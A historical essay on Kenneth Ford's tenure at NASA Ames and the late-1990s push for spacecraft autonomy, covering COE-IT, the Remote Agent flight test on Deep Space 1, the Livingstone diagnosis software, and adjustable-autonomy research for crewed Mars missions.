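# Kenneth Ford at NASA Ames: onboard autonomy and intelligent systems in the late 1990s

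## Ford's post at NASA Ames and what NASA wanted from computer science

Kenneth M. Ford is an American computer scientist who started the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) with Alberto Cañas at the University of West Florida in 1990. In the late 1990s he directed a NASA effort in computing research at the Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. NASA was then trying to give its spacecraft onboard autonomy, the ability to choose and carry out their own actions without waiting for commands from Earth. Ford described intelligent machines as a way to extend human reach. The software NASA flew and funded in those years provides some evidence of whether he was right.

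### The appointment

Before joining NASA, Ford earned his doctorate at Tulane in 1988 and taught computer science at a university in Pensacola. His institute worked on computer systems meant to amplify human thought and perception. According to Tulane University's short biography, *Kenneth M. Ford*, NASA asked him in January 1997 to develop and direct its new Center of Excellence in Information Technology (COE-IT) at Ames.

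The *Ames Research Center FY00 Implementation Plan* (2000) defined a center of excellence as an agency-wide leadership responsibility in one area of technology or knowledge. It was not a separate field installation, though NASA calls those "centers" too. Ford's job was to lead computing research for all of NASA from an office at Ames.

Ford held two titles at Ames, associate center director and director of COE-IT. As associate center director, he belonged to the senior staff. *Atmosphere of Freedom* (Bugos, 2014), NASA's official history of Ames, includes a group photograph from January 1998 that identifies him as "associate director for information technology". An undated Aviation Week notice, *NASA's Ames Research Center*, gives him nearly the same title and lists Steven Zornetzer, a neurobiologist from the Office of Naval Research, as director of the information systems directorate. Zornetzer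 ran operations and managed the staff of about 700.

The chief of the Computational Sciences Division held a more junior post that people sometimes confuse with Ford's. *Ames information technology hits new heights* (Ames Astrogram, October 1999) shows that the division sat inside Zornetzer's directorate, and NASA Ames Research Center counted the division's chief among its midlevel managers. The confusion probably comes from the division's best-known product, the Remote Agent software that commanded a spacecraft in May 1999. Bugos may have added to it by writing that Zornetzer hired the AI researcher Peter Norvig to remake a computational science "directorate."

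Ford most likely left NASA in the second half of 1999. Biographies tend to give him two years there, which would mean he left by early 1999 if counted from January 1997. But *Agencies' plans for robotic explorers hit high gear*, a trade report by Blank from August 1999, still calls him director of COE-IT. Blank could have repeated an old title, but Ford had spoken at the national AI conference in Orlando the month before and was giving out NASA budget figures, which suggests he had not left the previous winter. Tulane University also says that NASA awarded him its Outstanding Leadership Medal in July 1999 and that he returned to IHMC the same year. By January 2000, Ames had transferred the leadership of COE-IT to the head of Zornetzer's directorate. The "two years" is either a round number or a count from later in 1997, since Ford may not have started in the month NASA asked him.

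### What Ames already had

Ames had been working on artificial intelligence for about seventeen years when Ford arrived. Bugos traces the work to 1980, when Henry Lum acquired a computer that ran LISP, a programming language then standard in AI research. Lum had an AI plan for the center by 1984, and in June 1987 Ames formed an information sciences division to apply the technology to space missions. NASA was then planning an autonomous Mars rover and a space station that would do much of its own housekeeping, so its interest in autonomy predated Ford.

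Some of the early work had produced useful results well before 1997. Peter Cheeseman's program AutoClass looked for natural groupings in large data sets, and in July 1989 it found a new class of infrared stars in a satellite's catalog. Monte Zweben led a team that wrote software to schedule the refurbishing of the space shuttle between flights, which was difficult because planners could predict only half of the work in advance. From 1993 the software saved NASA $4 million a year. Peter Friedland's group worked with the Johnson Space Center to automate shuttle mission control and cut the labor-intensive tasks there by forty percent. Silvano Colombano helped develop a laptop program that advised astronauts on their experiments as the results came in. The astronauts called it "PI in a box", after the principal investigator whose advice it replaced. People still made the decisions when using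 these programs, and none of the programs commanded a spacecraft.

Ames had also begun bringing its AI researchers together with its specialists in human factors, the study of how people perceive, decide and make mistakes when they work with machines. It opened a human performance laboratory in 1990 and put up a building for AI and robotics next door in January 1992 so that the two groups could collaborate.

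COE-IT predated Ford's appointment and grew out of Ames's effort to survive budget cuts. Daniel Goldin, NASA's administrator, was reducing the agency's costs through what he called a zero base review, in which every program had to be justified from scratch. The April 1995 draft would have cut Ames from 1,678 civil servants to fewer than 1,000 within five years, which Bugos describes as too few for the center to remain viable. The center's managers and its supporters in Congress opposed the cuts. The final version, in May 1996, left Ames 1,300 posts and the lead role in information technology, astrobiology, and aviation safety and capacity. At a ceremony at Ames that month, Goldin declared that "the future of NASA lies in information technology and information systems".

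Ames had received the assignment before the ceremony and had handled it badly. Henry McDonald, who became director of Ames in March 1996, remembered Goldin telling him when they first met that he had given Ames "one plum assignment" and that Ames "hadn't executed it well". The manager in charge of information systems had left, and many of his staff had gone with him. McDonald brought in Jack Hansen as his deputy for research, and Hansen directed COE-IT before Ford did. NASA therefore wanted Ford to make Ames fulfill the role it had formally been given, more urgently than it wanted a vision of intelligent machines.

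### Why spacecraft should decide for themselves

Nobody can steer a distant spacecraft by hand, because radio signals take too long to reach it. Ford told the Orlando conference that one small message could take 25 minutes. When Remote Agent ran on the Deep Space 1 spacecraft in May 1999, the craft was 117 million miles from Earth, and a signal took about ten and a half minutes to cross that distance. If a controller had seen a fault in the data and responded instantly, the response would have reached the craft about 21 minutes after the fault occurred.

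Ford also said that robotic explorers "will not be able to send us all their raw data" and would therefore have to choose what to send. Blank reports this together with the 25-minute message, but the two limits are separate. No engineering can remove the delay, because it depends only on distance. The data rate also depends on the transmitter and the antennas at both ends, so a bigger dish on the ground would increase it.

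Then there was the cost of people. RIACS, the Research Institute for Advanced Computer Science, which worked under agreement with NASA at Ames, explained in its annual report for 1998–99 that spacecraft control relied on a relatively large team of highly skilled operators. This sat badly with Goldin's policy of "faster, better, cheaper", which called for more missions, each on a smaller budget. If every new spacecraft needed its own large team, the savings on hardware would leak away in operations. NASA Ames Research Center tied autonomy to the policy explicitly, predicting "more exploration at a much lower cost". (Ford used the slogan for another comparison as well: robotic craft, he said in Orlando, were faster, better and cheaper than human exploration.)

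The managers of Remote Agent made the same case. Doug Bernard of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, quoted in the Ames Astrogram issue headed *Memorial service set for aerodynamicist R.T. Jones* (1999), spoke of missions that had until recently looked too elaborate, too costly or too dependent on controllers on Earth. His Ames deputy, Pandu Nayak, expected existing ground teams to operate significantly more missions. The delay is physical and would exist under any budget, but the savings were a forecast by the people who had built the software, made a few months after a flight test that lasted only days.

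### A list of commands, or a goal

A made-up example shows what would change in practice. Suppose operators want a spacecraft to photograph an asteroid. In the traditional method, they write a list of timed commands: at 14:00 switch on the camera, at 14:20 begin turning toward the asteroid, at 14:30 take the picture, and at 14:31 switch the camera off. On the ground, they check every step against operating rules, such as never pointing the camera at the Sun and keeping total power draw under a limit, then transmit the list. The spacecraft carries out each command at its scheduled time. If the turn takes twelve minutes instead of the eight the operators allowed, the camera still takes the picture at 14:30, before it is pointing at the asteroid.

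Operators give the spacecraft a goal, such as a picture of the asteroid before 15:00, without listing the steps. The software on board now contains the operating rules that they used to apply on the ground. It works out that the camera must be on and the craft pointed the right way before the shutter opens. It puts the steps in order and checks that each has happened before starting the next, so a slow turn delays the picture. If the camera doesn't come on, the software can try a repair, and if that fails, it can make a new plan using the equipment that still works.

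Operators give up exact knowledge of what an autonomous spacecraft will do. RIACS acknowledged that Remote Agent could respond to an unexpected situation with a sequence of commands that no one had ever tested, and mission managers saw that as a risk. To address it, the team tested the software in layers, under many normal and abnormal conditions, until people had some confidence in the sequences it produced. This testing before launch offsets part of the labor that autonomy saves after launch, and the argument that autonomy cuts costs depends a good deal on how large that part is.

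### The plan and its three cornerstones

COE-IT worked with advisers from universities and industry for about two years to determine what computing NASA's future missions would require. The result was a document covering several NASA centers, *Information Technology at NASA: Accepting the Challenge of Excellence*. Ford was using the title by the summer of 1998, when he announced a talk at Stanford. In the talk's abstract, Ford (1998) wrote that computer scientists at the agency were making machines "to extend human reach further than ever before".

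The plan set out three research "cornerstones". Automated reasoning for autonomous systems covered spacecraft and rovers that could plan for themselves and handle their own faults, with Remote Agent as the early example. High-performance computing and networking included supercomputers and NASA's share in a project to build networks 100 to 1,000 times faster than the Internet at the time. Human-centered computing meant treating people and machines as one system in design, and it included the aids to thought and perception that Ford called cognitive prostheses.

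Ames had already worked in all three areas. Supercomputing was its oldest strength, going back to 1972, when it took delivery of the Illiac IV, the first massively parallel computer. The plan combined the three areas into a single program with five shared uses: robotic exploration, aviation operations, human exploration of space, engineering design by teams working in virtual environments, and making sense of scientific data. NASA expected one set of Earth-observing satellites to produce about a terabyte of data a day. Spacecraft autonomy drew the most public attention, but it was one part of a broad effort. The plan also shaped work beyond the civil service staff, since RIACS arranged most of its research under the same three headings.

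Human-centered computing required a reorganization. All of the center's human factors specialists worked in aeronautics, and Bugos records that Zornetzer persuaded McDonald to move half of them into Zornetzer's organization. Zornetzer also removed a distraction by handing network research and the upkeep of the center's computing infrastructure to another department.

### Hiring, review and money

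NASA Ames Research Center reported in January 2000 that it had recruited over 100 computer scientists in two years. It did so at the height of the internet boom, when private firms a few miles away were competing to hire the same people. Bugos attributes the success to interesting problems and the freedom to work on them. RIACS grew from 3 scientists to 20 in the two years to September 1999. Ames also began peer review of all the information technology programs it performed or managed, arguing that good researchers would rather answer to competent judges than to factions. It counted more than 130 research partners in industry and government, and the people it recruited to find more included a Silicon Valley chief executive and a recently retired vice admiral.

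These are the center's own figures, from a document written partly to show headquarters that it deserved the role. They measure effort rather than results, although a hundred new researchers and a review system are good conditions for research.

Ford said in the summer of 1999 that $20 million to $30 million of NASA's $200 million information technology budget was going into AI development, and that he expected the amount to rise. That autumn, Zornetzer told his staff that the directorate's budget might grow by 35 percent over three years, helped by a new Intelligent Systems program.

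Bugos describes no open quarrel over the changes at COE-IT, but there are hints of friction elsewhere. NASA Ames Research Center wrote that NASA must learn to eradicate a "not invented here" mentality, and Zornetzer compared the directorate's recent past to a raft ride through rapids, with turbulence behind and more to come. Neither remark identifies who objected or to what.

Ford's own contribution is also hard to isolate. He inherited the COE-IT designation, the AI researchers, the human factors laboratory and the supercomputers. The plan, the peer review and the recruiting drive date from his time as director. But Bugos credits Zornetzer with the hiring and the reorganization, and the only decisive act he attributes to Ford alone is introducing Zornetzer to McDonald. It seems fair to credit Ford with the direction of the research and with finding Zornetzer, who built the organization to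 carry it out.

In 2003, after Ford had left the post, Goldin's successor, Sean O'Keefe, moved responsibility for programs back to headquarters, and the centers of excellence ended across NASA. Ames lost its information technology funding, and many of its specialists left for private firms. In October 2004 the center's public web page, NASA Ames Research Center's *Information Technology*, still opened with Ford's 1998 lines about humans as explorers and makers of things, almost word for word. It then turned to reducing costs and enhancing mission capability, where Ford had written about extending human reach.

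## Remote Agent: software that commanded a spacecraft in May 1999

Ford's plan for computing at NASA used Remote Agent as its early example of automated reasoning, but he did not start the project. Spacecraft engineers from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and AI researchers from JPL and Ames began it in May 1995, twenty months before NASA asked him to come to Ames. In *Remote Agent Experiment*, the team's report on the flight, Bernard, Gamble and colleagues thank him among about thirty people for their support and encouragement.

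### From flight software to a six-day experiment

The work in 1995 was a six-month trial to see whether AI programs could operate a spacecraft. The demonstration that November went well enough for NASA to choose the software for Deep Space 1, the first spacecraft in a program to test new technology in flight. In *A Model-Based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, Williams and Nayak (1996) described the software's three parts as the spacecraft's "core autonomy architecture".

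In March 1997 the project overhauled its autonomy software, adopted Mars Pathfinder's flight software as its new base, and reduced Remote Agent to an experiment of at most six days during a quiet stretch of the cruise. Bernard and colleagues record the decision without explaining it. A reasonable guess is that schedule and risk both mattered, since launch was nineteen months away and Pathfinder's software was already running on a spacecraft bound for Mars.

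The change also separated the Remote Agent team from the people flying the spacecraft. The project told the team to minimize contact, and the two groups had no significant dealings between December 1997 and February 1999. Remote Agent first ran with the real flight software in November 1998, a month after launch.

The whole effort cost $8 million: $500,000 for the 1995 demonstration, $4.5 million while Remote Agent was still planned as flight software, and $3 million for the experiment. The team had spent more than half the money before Remote Agent became an experiment, though it reused much of what it had written.

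### Three programs and a model of the spacecraft

Programmers of conventional flight software specify what the computer should do in each situation they foresee. The Remote Agent team instead wrote general problem-solving programs, which it called engines, and separate descriptions of how the spacecraft behaves, which it called models. Engineers on another mission could reuse the engines and write new models. Computer scientists call this approach model-based reasoning.

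The planner/scheduler turned goals into a timetable. The goals for the flight were to spend an hour a day working out the craft's position from pictures of asteroids and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The planner kept a timeline for each subsystem and filled it with blocks, each representing an action or condition that lasted for some interval. The model supplied the constraints between blocks. A block of thrusting, for example, needed 2,416 watts and had to fall within a period when the craft pointed steadily in one direction, and the engine had to be on standby immediately before and after it. Adding thrust to a plan therefore meant adding a pointing block, which could require adding a turn, and so on.

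When the planner had several options, it used rules of thumb to pick one. If that choice led to a contradiction, the planner went back to the most recent decision and tried another option, a method called backtracking search. A finished plan contained 15 to 25 activities and 90 to 134 constraints, and took 50 to 90 minutes to produce on the spacecraft's slow processor.

The executive carried out the plan by breaking each activity into commands and sending them to the ordinary flight software, which still operated the hardware. It then tried to maintain the result of each command. If a plan required a device to be on from noon until two and it went off at one, the executive would try to turn it back on.

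Livingstone inferred the state of the hardware. Its model listed a few possible modes for each component. For a switch, these were on, off, popped on, popped off, stuck on, stuck off and unknown. Every mode except unknown constrained the sensor readings, and Livingstone searched for the most likely combination of modes that was consistent with the commands sent and the readings received.

If the executive commanded a switch off, its position sensor might still read "on" while its current sensor showed that the current had dropped to zero. A broken position sensor would explain both readings, but a switch stuck on would explain them only if the current sensor were also broken, so Livingstone would diagnose a broken position sensor. It used the same model to find repairs, by searching for the least demanding set of commands that would bring the hardware to the state the executive needed.

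The models were deliberately coarse. They described a current as "not zero" rather than giving its value in amps, so they were easier to write early in a project, before anyone knew the hardware in detail. The "unknown" mode allowed Livingstone to infer that a part had failed in a way no engineer had foreseen.

### A camera that would not switch off

The flight included a simulated fault that exercised all three programs. The plan called for turning the camera off after it photographed asteroids. The team fed Remote Agent false readings showing that the camera's power switch was still on.

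Livingstone compared the readings with what its model predicted after an "off" command, and they did not match. The most likely explanation was that the switch was still on, and the simplest repair was to repeat the command. Repeating it several times did not work, so Livingstone classed the switch as permanently stuck and reported that no repair remained. The executive then abandoned the rest of the plan, put the spacecraft into safe standby and sent the planner a description of its current state, including the camera that could not be turned off. The planner made a new plan for the same goals that allowed for the camera's continued power use, and the executive resumed work.

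In March 1999 the Deep Space 1 project decided that Remote Agent should not switch the camera off after each use, because the project was worried about the effect on temperatures. The team kept the simulated fault active for the whole run, so no "off" command ever reached the camera. This met the project's demand and gave the software a fault to diagnose.

### How much to hand over

Mission managers did not have to accept all of this at once. Bernard and colleagues set out six levels at which operators could use the software:

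| Level | On the ground | On the spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operators send commands in real time | Flight software obeys, without the executive |
| 2 | Operators write a sequence of commands | The executive runs the sequence |
| 3 | The team prepares a complete plan | The executive runs the plan |
| 4 | The team prepares a plan and sends it as goals | The planner checks it and the executive runs it |
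| 5 | The team prepares a plan with some goals not worked out | The planner completes it and the executive runs it |
| 6 | Operators state goals | The planner makes the plan and the executive runs it |

This is a simple form of adjustable autonomy, in which people can change how much a machine decides for itself while it is running. The team planned to build confidence with a 12-hour run at level 3, then move to level 6. Operators could shut the experiment down with a single command, and the spacecraft's ordinary fault protection could also shut it down.

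### What testing could cover

The planner worried the spacecraft team most and had the most bugs. Between April 1997 and April 1999, developers and testers filed 580 problem reports, of which 233 concerned the planner, 100 the executive and 85 Livingstone. Many of the planner's problems appeared in the last four months, after formal testing had ended. In most of them, the planner was working as designed but could not find a plan in the time allowed.

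Bernard and colleagues trace this to several causes. The tests had assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. The project had also asked for less thrusting, so the team had compressed a six-day scenario into two days and lost the slack that had made planning easy. Finally, the test generator varied parameters in pairs, but one of the failures depended on particular values of three parameters: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next photography session and the length of a turn.

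A fault could force a new plan at any second of the two-day run, which gave 172,800 possible starting times, more than the team could test. One of the realistic testbeds ran no faster than the spacecraft, and the team completed ten tests on it in four weeks. The team worked out by hand 25 moments at which the shape of the plan would change, and ran 88 cases at, near or between them. These cases revealed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail at about 0.5 percent of starting times, or roughly 14 minutes spread over the two days. The team prepared a procedure in case that happened.

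The formal test program took four half-time engineers six months, or about one person-year. That is modest, but the tests covered a two-day scenario and only some of the spacecraft's subsystems.

Fixing bugs became harder as the flight approached, because any change to the code required another round of tests. A review board rejected six of the last ten changes developers proposed. It often preferred to fly with a known bug and arrange the scenario so the bug would not matter.

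### The flight

The project had set aside three weeks for the experiment, starting on May 10. On May 6, Deep Space 1 suffered a real anomaly and entered safe mode. People on the ground needed about a week to restore it. With an asteroid encounter due in July, the project could spare only the week of May 17, so it skipped the 12-hour run and went straight to onboard planning.

Remote Agent took control shortly after 11 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, May 17. The planner soon began backtracking far more than it had on the ground the day before, which alarmed some of the team, but it still produced a correct plan. It had been solving a slightly different problem because the file of target asteroids on the spacecraft differed from the one on the testbed. The simulated camera fault, the new plan, the turns and the photographs all went as intended, and the ion engine started.

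At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team saw that Remote Agent had not turned the engine off when it should have. The executive had stopped partway through the plan, though the spacecraft was healthy. Operators used low-level commands to gather information and then ended the run, with about 70 percent of the objectives met.

By late afternoon they had found the cause, a deadlock. Two threads, parts of the executive that ran at the same time, were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The deadlock depended on very precise timing and had never occurred in thousands of opportunities on the ground.

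The team wrote a patch, but the project declined to send it because there had been too little time to test it. Instead, the team designed and tested a six-hour scenario overnight to cover the remaining objectives, and the project accepted the small risk of a second deadlock. The run began on Friday morning, May 21. As the engine started up, a sensor message was lost between the flight software and Remote Agent, and Livingstone's estimate of the engine's state no longer matched its actual state. The mismatch did no harm, and nobody established why the message was lost. The run finished, and the team counted all of its objectives as met.

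JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) credited Remote Agent with "diagnosing its own problems", including this one. That is generous, because Livingstone's models covered switches, valves, thrusters and other hardware, but not the executive's threads. The detailed record the software sent back was a great help, but people found the bug by reading it.

All four hardware failures in the demonstration were simulated: the camera switch, an electronics unit that needed resetting, a bad sensor and a thruster valve stuck shut. JPL said so, though not always prominently. Its *Futuristic Software Demonstrated On Deep Space 1 Wins NASA Award* (1999), which announced that Remote Agent had shared NASA's Software of the Year award, reported that the software had "detected, diagnosed and fixed problems" several paragraphs before mentioning that scientists had created them. Simulation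 was a reasonable choice because nobody could count on a real failure during such a short test. With simulated failures, the flight showed that the software could handle faults its designers had chosen and rehearsed.

### The same error, two years earlier

Researchers at Ames had already found a bug of this kind in the executive. In April and May 1997, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues examined part of it with a model checker, as *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes. Unlike an ordinary test, which just runs the program, a model checker works through every order in which the concurrent tasks in a simplified version of the program could interleave, and reports any order that breaks a stated rule.

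The analysis found five errors, four of them concurrency errors that the developers thought testing would probably have missed. One was in a task that watched for changes in the spacecraft's state. The task checked for new events and, if there were none, went to sleep until the next signal. If a signal arrived after the check but before the task fell asleep, the task missed it and went to sleep anyway. The fix was to prevent interruptions between the check and the sleep.

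The deadlock in flight followed the same pattern in another part of the executive, which programmers wrote after the 1997 analysis had ended. Havelund and colleagues had set out to evaluate the method and had no staff to check the rest of the code. After the flight, they gave themselves a weekend to find the bug without help from the Remote Agent team. They already knew the failure involved messages between the planner and the executive, and several recognized the pattern from 1997. One group picked out about 700 suspicious lines, a second built a model of them, and the model checker found the deadlock on Sunday morning.

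In the 1997 analysis, translating 3,000 lines of Lisp into a 500-line model took twelve person-weeks, and running the checks took one more. The labor and expertise required have remained obstacles to using formal methods. In *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, Chien (2022) surveyed later autonomy software and found that, with a few exceptions, projects had limited formal methods to automatic tools that scan code for common mistakes.

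### What flew afterwards

The team expected other missions to use Remote Agent or its parts, and Ames rewrote Livingstone in C++ for two experimental vehicles, the X-34 and X-37. NASA cancelled those programs before the software could fly. In 2004, Livingstone 2 went instead to Earth Observing-1, a satellite already in orbit. Livingstone 2's main advance was that it could track several possible explanations of a fault and revise them as new readings arrived.

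Hayden, Sweet and Shulman report in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment* that Livingstone 2 passed 16 of 17 simulated fault scenarios and then monitored the satellite for at least 143 days. No real fault occurred in the equipment it covered during that time. It raised two false alarms, both because it received sensor readings without first receiving the commands that had caused them.

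Livingstone 2 shared the satellite with JPL's Autonomous Sciencecraft software, which had its own planner and executive. The JPL software analyzed images on board and changed the observing plan to take more pictures of whatever looked interesting. Livingstone 2 remained an experiment. NASA planned a six-month demonstration of the JPL software, but according to Chien it became the mission's main operating software and ran until 2017.

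Onboard autonomy has also been used on Mars, usually for narrower jobs. A program called AEGIS has chosen targets for instruments on successive rovers, using criteria set by scientists. In 2022 JPL was preparing a planner to schedule most of the Perseverance rover's activities, including when it slept and woke. The planner was due to begin operating in 2023.

Engineers were still working toward some of Remote Agent's aims in 2026. That August, NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* (2026) described detecting and repairing faults without human help as a challenge for fully autonomous missions. In October, NASA (2026) announced the first simulated flight of Dragonfly, a rotorcraft designed to fly itself over Saturn's moon Titan. Bernard and colleagues had written that a spacecraft could in principle carry all its goals from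 launch and need no further instructions. Wall's *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (2026) reported that AstroForge, a private company, planned to attempt a mission with no commands from the ground after the craft separated from its rocket.

### Why missions did not adopt the whole system

The fullest explanation concerns Livingstone and comes from Kurien and Moreno (2010), one of whom had worked on Remote Agent. In *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft*, they wrote that no spacecraft project had adopted Livingstone in operations, and that they knew of none that had adopted any other model-based diagnosis system. They proposed estimating the maximum benefit that a perfect diagnosis system could have provided to a mission that had already flown. After applying this method to the Mars Exploration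 Rovers, they concluded that some of their own assumptions about the benefits had been wrong.

The benefits could shrink because they depend on a fault occurring in a part that the model covers, and on an onboard repair being worth more than what the mission would have done anyway. Earth Observing-1 went 143 days without such a fault. Deep Space 1 had a real anomaly eleven days before the experiment, and its conventional software put it in a safe state until people could repair it. The mission lost a week, which most missions can spare while they are cruising between planets.

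Conventional fault protection is also easy to understand. On Earth Observing-1, much of it consisted of simple rules, such as shutting down equipment when the battery's charge fell below a limit. Hayden and colleagues point out that these rules cannot identify the root cause of a problem, so a single power failure can set off many alarms on the display. But engineers can write and inspect each rule separately, and can turn off one that misfires.

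The planner had different drawbacks. It took most of an hour or longer to make a plan, which was too slow for emergencies. Only one or two people on the team knew how to write the file of goals, which Bernard and colleagues call a "black art". The team could not add late changes in the spacecraft's operating rules to the models, because each would have required too much retesting. The team was already working on better tools and a version in C++, so these were problems with the software of 1999 more than with onboard planning in general.

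The long run on Earth Observing-1 supports that reading. Several layers of protection around its planner could each block an unsafe command, and the developers had reviewed more than 80 ways a wrong command might harm the satellite. The planner was also useful more often than Livingstone, because it could improve the choice of images whether or not anything broke.

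## The Intelligent Systems program and its plans for astronauts working with machines

The Remote Agent team designed its software for an uncrewed spacecraft. NASA also hoped to send people to Mars, where a crew would face the same radio delay and also have to keep a life-support system running. The Intelligent Systems program, which Ames led for all of NASA, was meant to serve both kinds of mission.

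In its plan for fiscal 2000, NASA Ames Research Center called the Intelligent Systems program essential to the success of COE-IT. Most of NASA's existing computing research served aeronautics and was aimed about five years ahead. The new program would focus on what missions would need in 5 to 15 years. Ames proposed a one-year pilot followed by five-year phases that NASA could renew or let lapse, with an outside review before each phase. Ames hoped this structure would support longer-term research than NASA's fixed-length projects usually allowed, while keeping their accountability.

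Daniel Cooke, a computer science professor at Texas Tech University, managed the program. His paper *An Overview of NASA's Intelligent Systems Program* gives no budget for it. Zornetzer's budget forecast for his directorate is only a rough guide to the program's size, because it also covered other work.

### Four elements and an argument from aeronautics

The first of the program's four elements, automated reasoning, continued the work on Remote Agent. Cooke compared writing conventional flight software to raising a child on a list of prohibitions, such as never hitting back and never throwing rocks. Eventually the child meets a situation the list doesn't cover. Cooke wanted software that worked more like the golden rule, with general principles it could apply to unforeseen events, and he expected model-based reasoning to provide them. His comparison leaves out that checking everything a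 general principle might lead to is harder than checking a list, a difficulty Remote Agent's testers knew well.

Intelligent data understanding dealt with the nearly two terabytes of data that NASA received each day from Earth-observing satellites. Cooke hoped that researchers could reduce a large data set to a short algorithm that could reproduce it, which would compress the data and might also help explain them. Revolutionary computing concerned quantum and molecular computers, which might one day save weight and power on a spacecraft. The program worked on languages and algorithms for these machines and left others to build them. The fourth element was human-centered computing.

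Cooke thought NASA could now advance computer science as it had advanced aeronautics in the twentieth century. He argued that computer companies wanted results they could sell soon, which pushed research toward small, safe improvements, while NASA needed bigger advances. NASA also had hard problems on which to test new ideas, and Cooke thought theoretical computer science badly lacked organized experiments. He wanted theorists to keep working with the engineers who turned their ideas into products. His model was the physicist Richard Feynman's wartime trip from Los Alamos to Oak Ridge, where Feynman explained the theory to engineers, who then fixed serious problems in their plant designs.

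The point about commercial incentives is plausible, but it is hard to run experiments on a space mission. Engineers can repeat a wind-tunnel test as often as they like, whereas Remote Agent got two short runs on one spacecraft, in scenarios arranged to avoid known bugs. Cooke also called his program the first coherent national initiative focused on computer science. That claim is hard to reconcile with the federal high-performance computing program, since Ames was already managing NASA's share of it.

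### Mission control in a box

NASA Ames Research Center wanted human-centered computing to account for people's perceptual, cognitive and social abilities in the design of mission operations. Cooke described it more narrowly, leaving out social abilities. He wanted the best combination of people and machines, in which machines did what they did best and people were free for creative work.

His main example was a crew on Mars. Controllers on Earth could not guide astronauts there from minute to minute, so software would have to do much of the controllers' routine work. Cooke called this "mission ops in a box".

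Researchers at Ames and the Johnson Space Center had already looked at how much work it would take to maintain equipment on Mars. In 1998, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues noted in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* that dozens of people monitored a space shuttle's systems around the clock during a flight. They compared this with a possible timetable for eight astronauts spending 600 days on Mars, which gave each astronaut seven hours a day for productive work such as exploration and one hour for monitoring, inspecting and repairing equipment. The researchers expected a real crew of four to six, which would mean more upkeep per person. In a recent test at Johnson, four people in a sealed chamber had spent about an hour and a half a day on maintenance and repair, even though they had only a small part of the equipment a Mars base would need and engineers supported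 them at all hours.

Cooke assigned machines the scheduling and control of the mission and the details of looking after the vehicle, leaving discovery to people. He wrote that people excel at connecting ideas that seem unrelated and computers do not, but that computers outperform people at routine and sometimes tedious mental work. He saw this as the next step after machines took over physical labor in the industrial age. Computers were now taking over the duller kinds of reasoning, as tax software had done.

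This was a claim about the computers available around 2000. If computers became better than people at some of the work Cooke had reserved for people, then by his own principle, computers should do that work.

His division of work also overlooks tasks that are dull but physical. In the Mars base that Dorais and colleagues imagined, software traces a fault in the power plant to one part of a circuit, and two astronauts then go outside to repair it. The crew also has to change a wick in the water processor that day. Even with excellent software, a crew might spend much of its time on maintenance.

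### Who decides at each level

Astronauts would also sometimes want to take over from the software. Many automated systems offered only two settings, automatic and manual. Dorais and colleagues proposed adjustable autonomy with many levels, and a person, another system or the machine itself could change the level. A rover that needed commands like "go straight 10 meters" at a lower level might accept "find evidence of stratification in a rock" at a higher one. It might also run more of its own subsystems, override a person's command in more circumstances, or work unattended for longer.

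They argued in part that much of the effort in designing a fully independent rover goes into situations it will probably never encounter, and that it is simpler to design one that can request help from a person.

They had a working example in the life-support system from the 91-day chamber test in the fall of 1997. Plants in a second chamber turned carbon dioxide from the crew's breath into oxygen. Burning solid waste in an incinerator used oxygen and produced more carbon dioxide. Software called 3T, for its three tiers, managed the flow of gases between the chambers, and a person could take over any tier.

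| Tier | What it decides | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | How to share stored oxygen between the crew and the incinerator, and when to use the airlock for crops or for burning waste | The planner or a person |
| Sequencer | Which gas flows to start or stop, and how to respond to a problem | The sequencer or a person |
| Control skills | How to operate the hardware from moment to moment | The software, using settings a person can adjust, or a person directly |

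An engineer could turn off automatic control of just the oxygen, reroute the flow by hand to test an idea, and then return control to the software. The manual commands still went through the software, which did not overwrite them. The software could also prompt people for information its sensors couldn't supply, such as the result of a laboratory analysis.

The system ran day and night for 73 days. In earlier tests, engineers had spent at least 16 hours a day at the life-support workstation. With the system, gas transfer took them 6 to 8 hours a week, plus 6 hours each time they burned waste and 3 hours for each harvest, or about 20 hours a week in all. The comparison probably overstates the saving, because the earlier figure covers the whole workstation and the later one covers only gas transfer. The software also saved work for the test's engineers, not the crew in the chamber, so the result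 is better evidence for smaller ground teams than for a self-sufficient crew.

In another use, closer to Cooke's box, 3T tracked astronauts operating the shuttle's robot arm and checked for malfunctions and missed steps, which was normally a flight controller's job. Engineers ran it on the ground during two shuttle flights in 1996 and 1997, without the crews' knowledge. It kept track of the work even when data dropped out or astronauts skipped a procedure.

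### In the loop or out of it

NASA Ames Research Center summed up automated reasoning as "taking the programmer out of the loop", so one element of the program was trying to remove people while another was trying to put them at the center.

Some of this conflict is only in the wording. If scientists can state a problem in their own terms, without having to program a solution, they gain control because they no longer need a programmer. But Ames also wanted spacecraft to operate on their own, which does take decisions away from people.

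Distance largely determines how far the two aims can be reconciled. An astronaut on Mars could take the controls of a nearby rover when it reached dangerous ground. A radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars and back, so a controller on Earth mostly has to decide beforehand how much to leave to the rover.

William Clancey, on leave from Ford's institute in Florida, was the chief scientist for human-centered computing at Ames. In Obrist's *Interview with Bill Clancey*, he describes his group and the automated reasoning group as "part of one picture". His example was a Mars habitat with a limited supply of oxygen, which is needed for the incinerator, the crew's experiments and the rover they will take on a long trip in two days. If the software has the crew's plans, it can put off burning the waste until a later day.

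Designers of such software would need to know how crews work in practice. Clancey began his career in medical expert systems, programs that match descriptions of patients to diseases and treatments, but came to think that they left out most of medical practice. For example, a physician examines the patient, and a nurse may already have asked the first questions. For NASA, he joined expeditions in the Arctic and studied them as a member of the group, looking for lessons that would apply on Mars. He knew that some might not apply because Mars has different gravity. NASA has not yet sent a crew there, so no mission has tested the lessons.

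### MAPGEN and the 2004 Mars rovers

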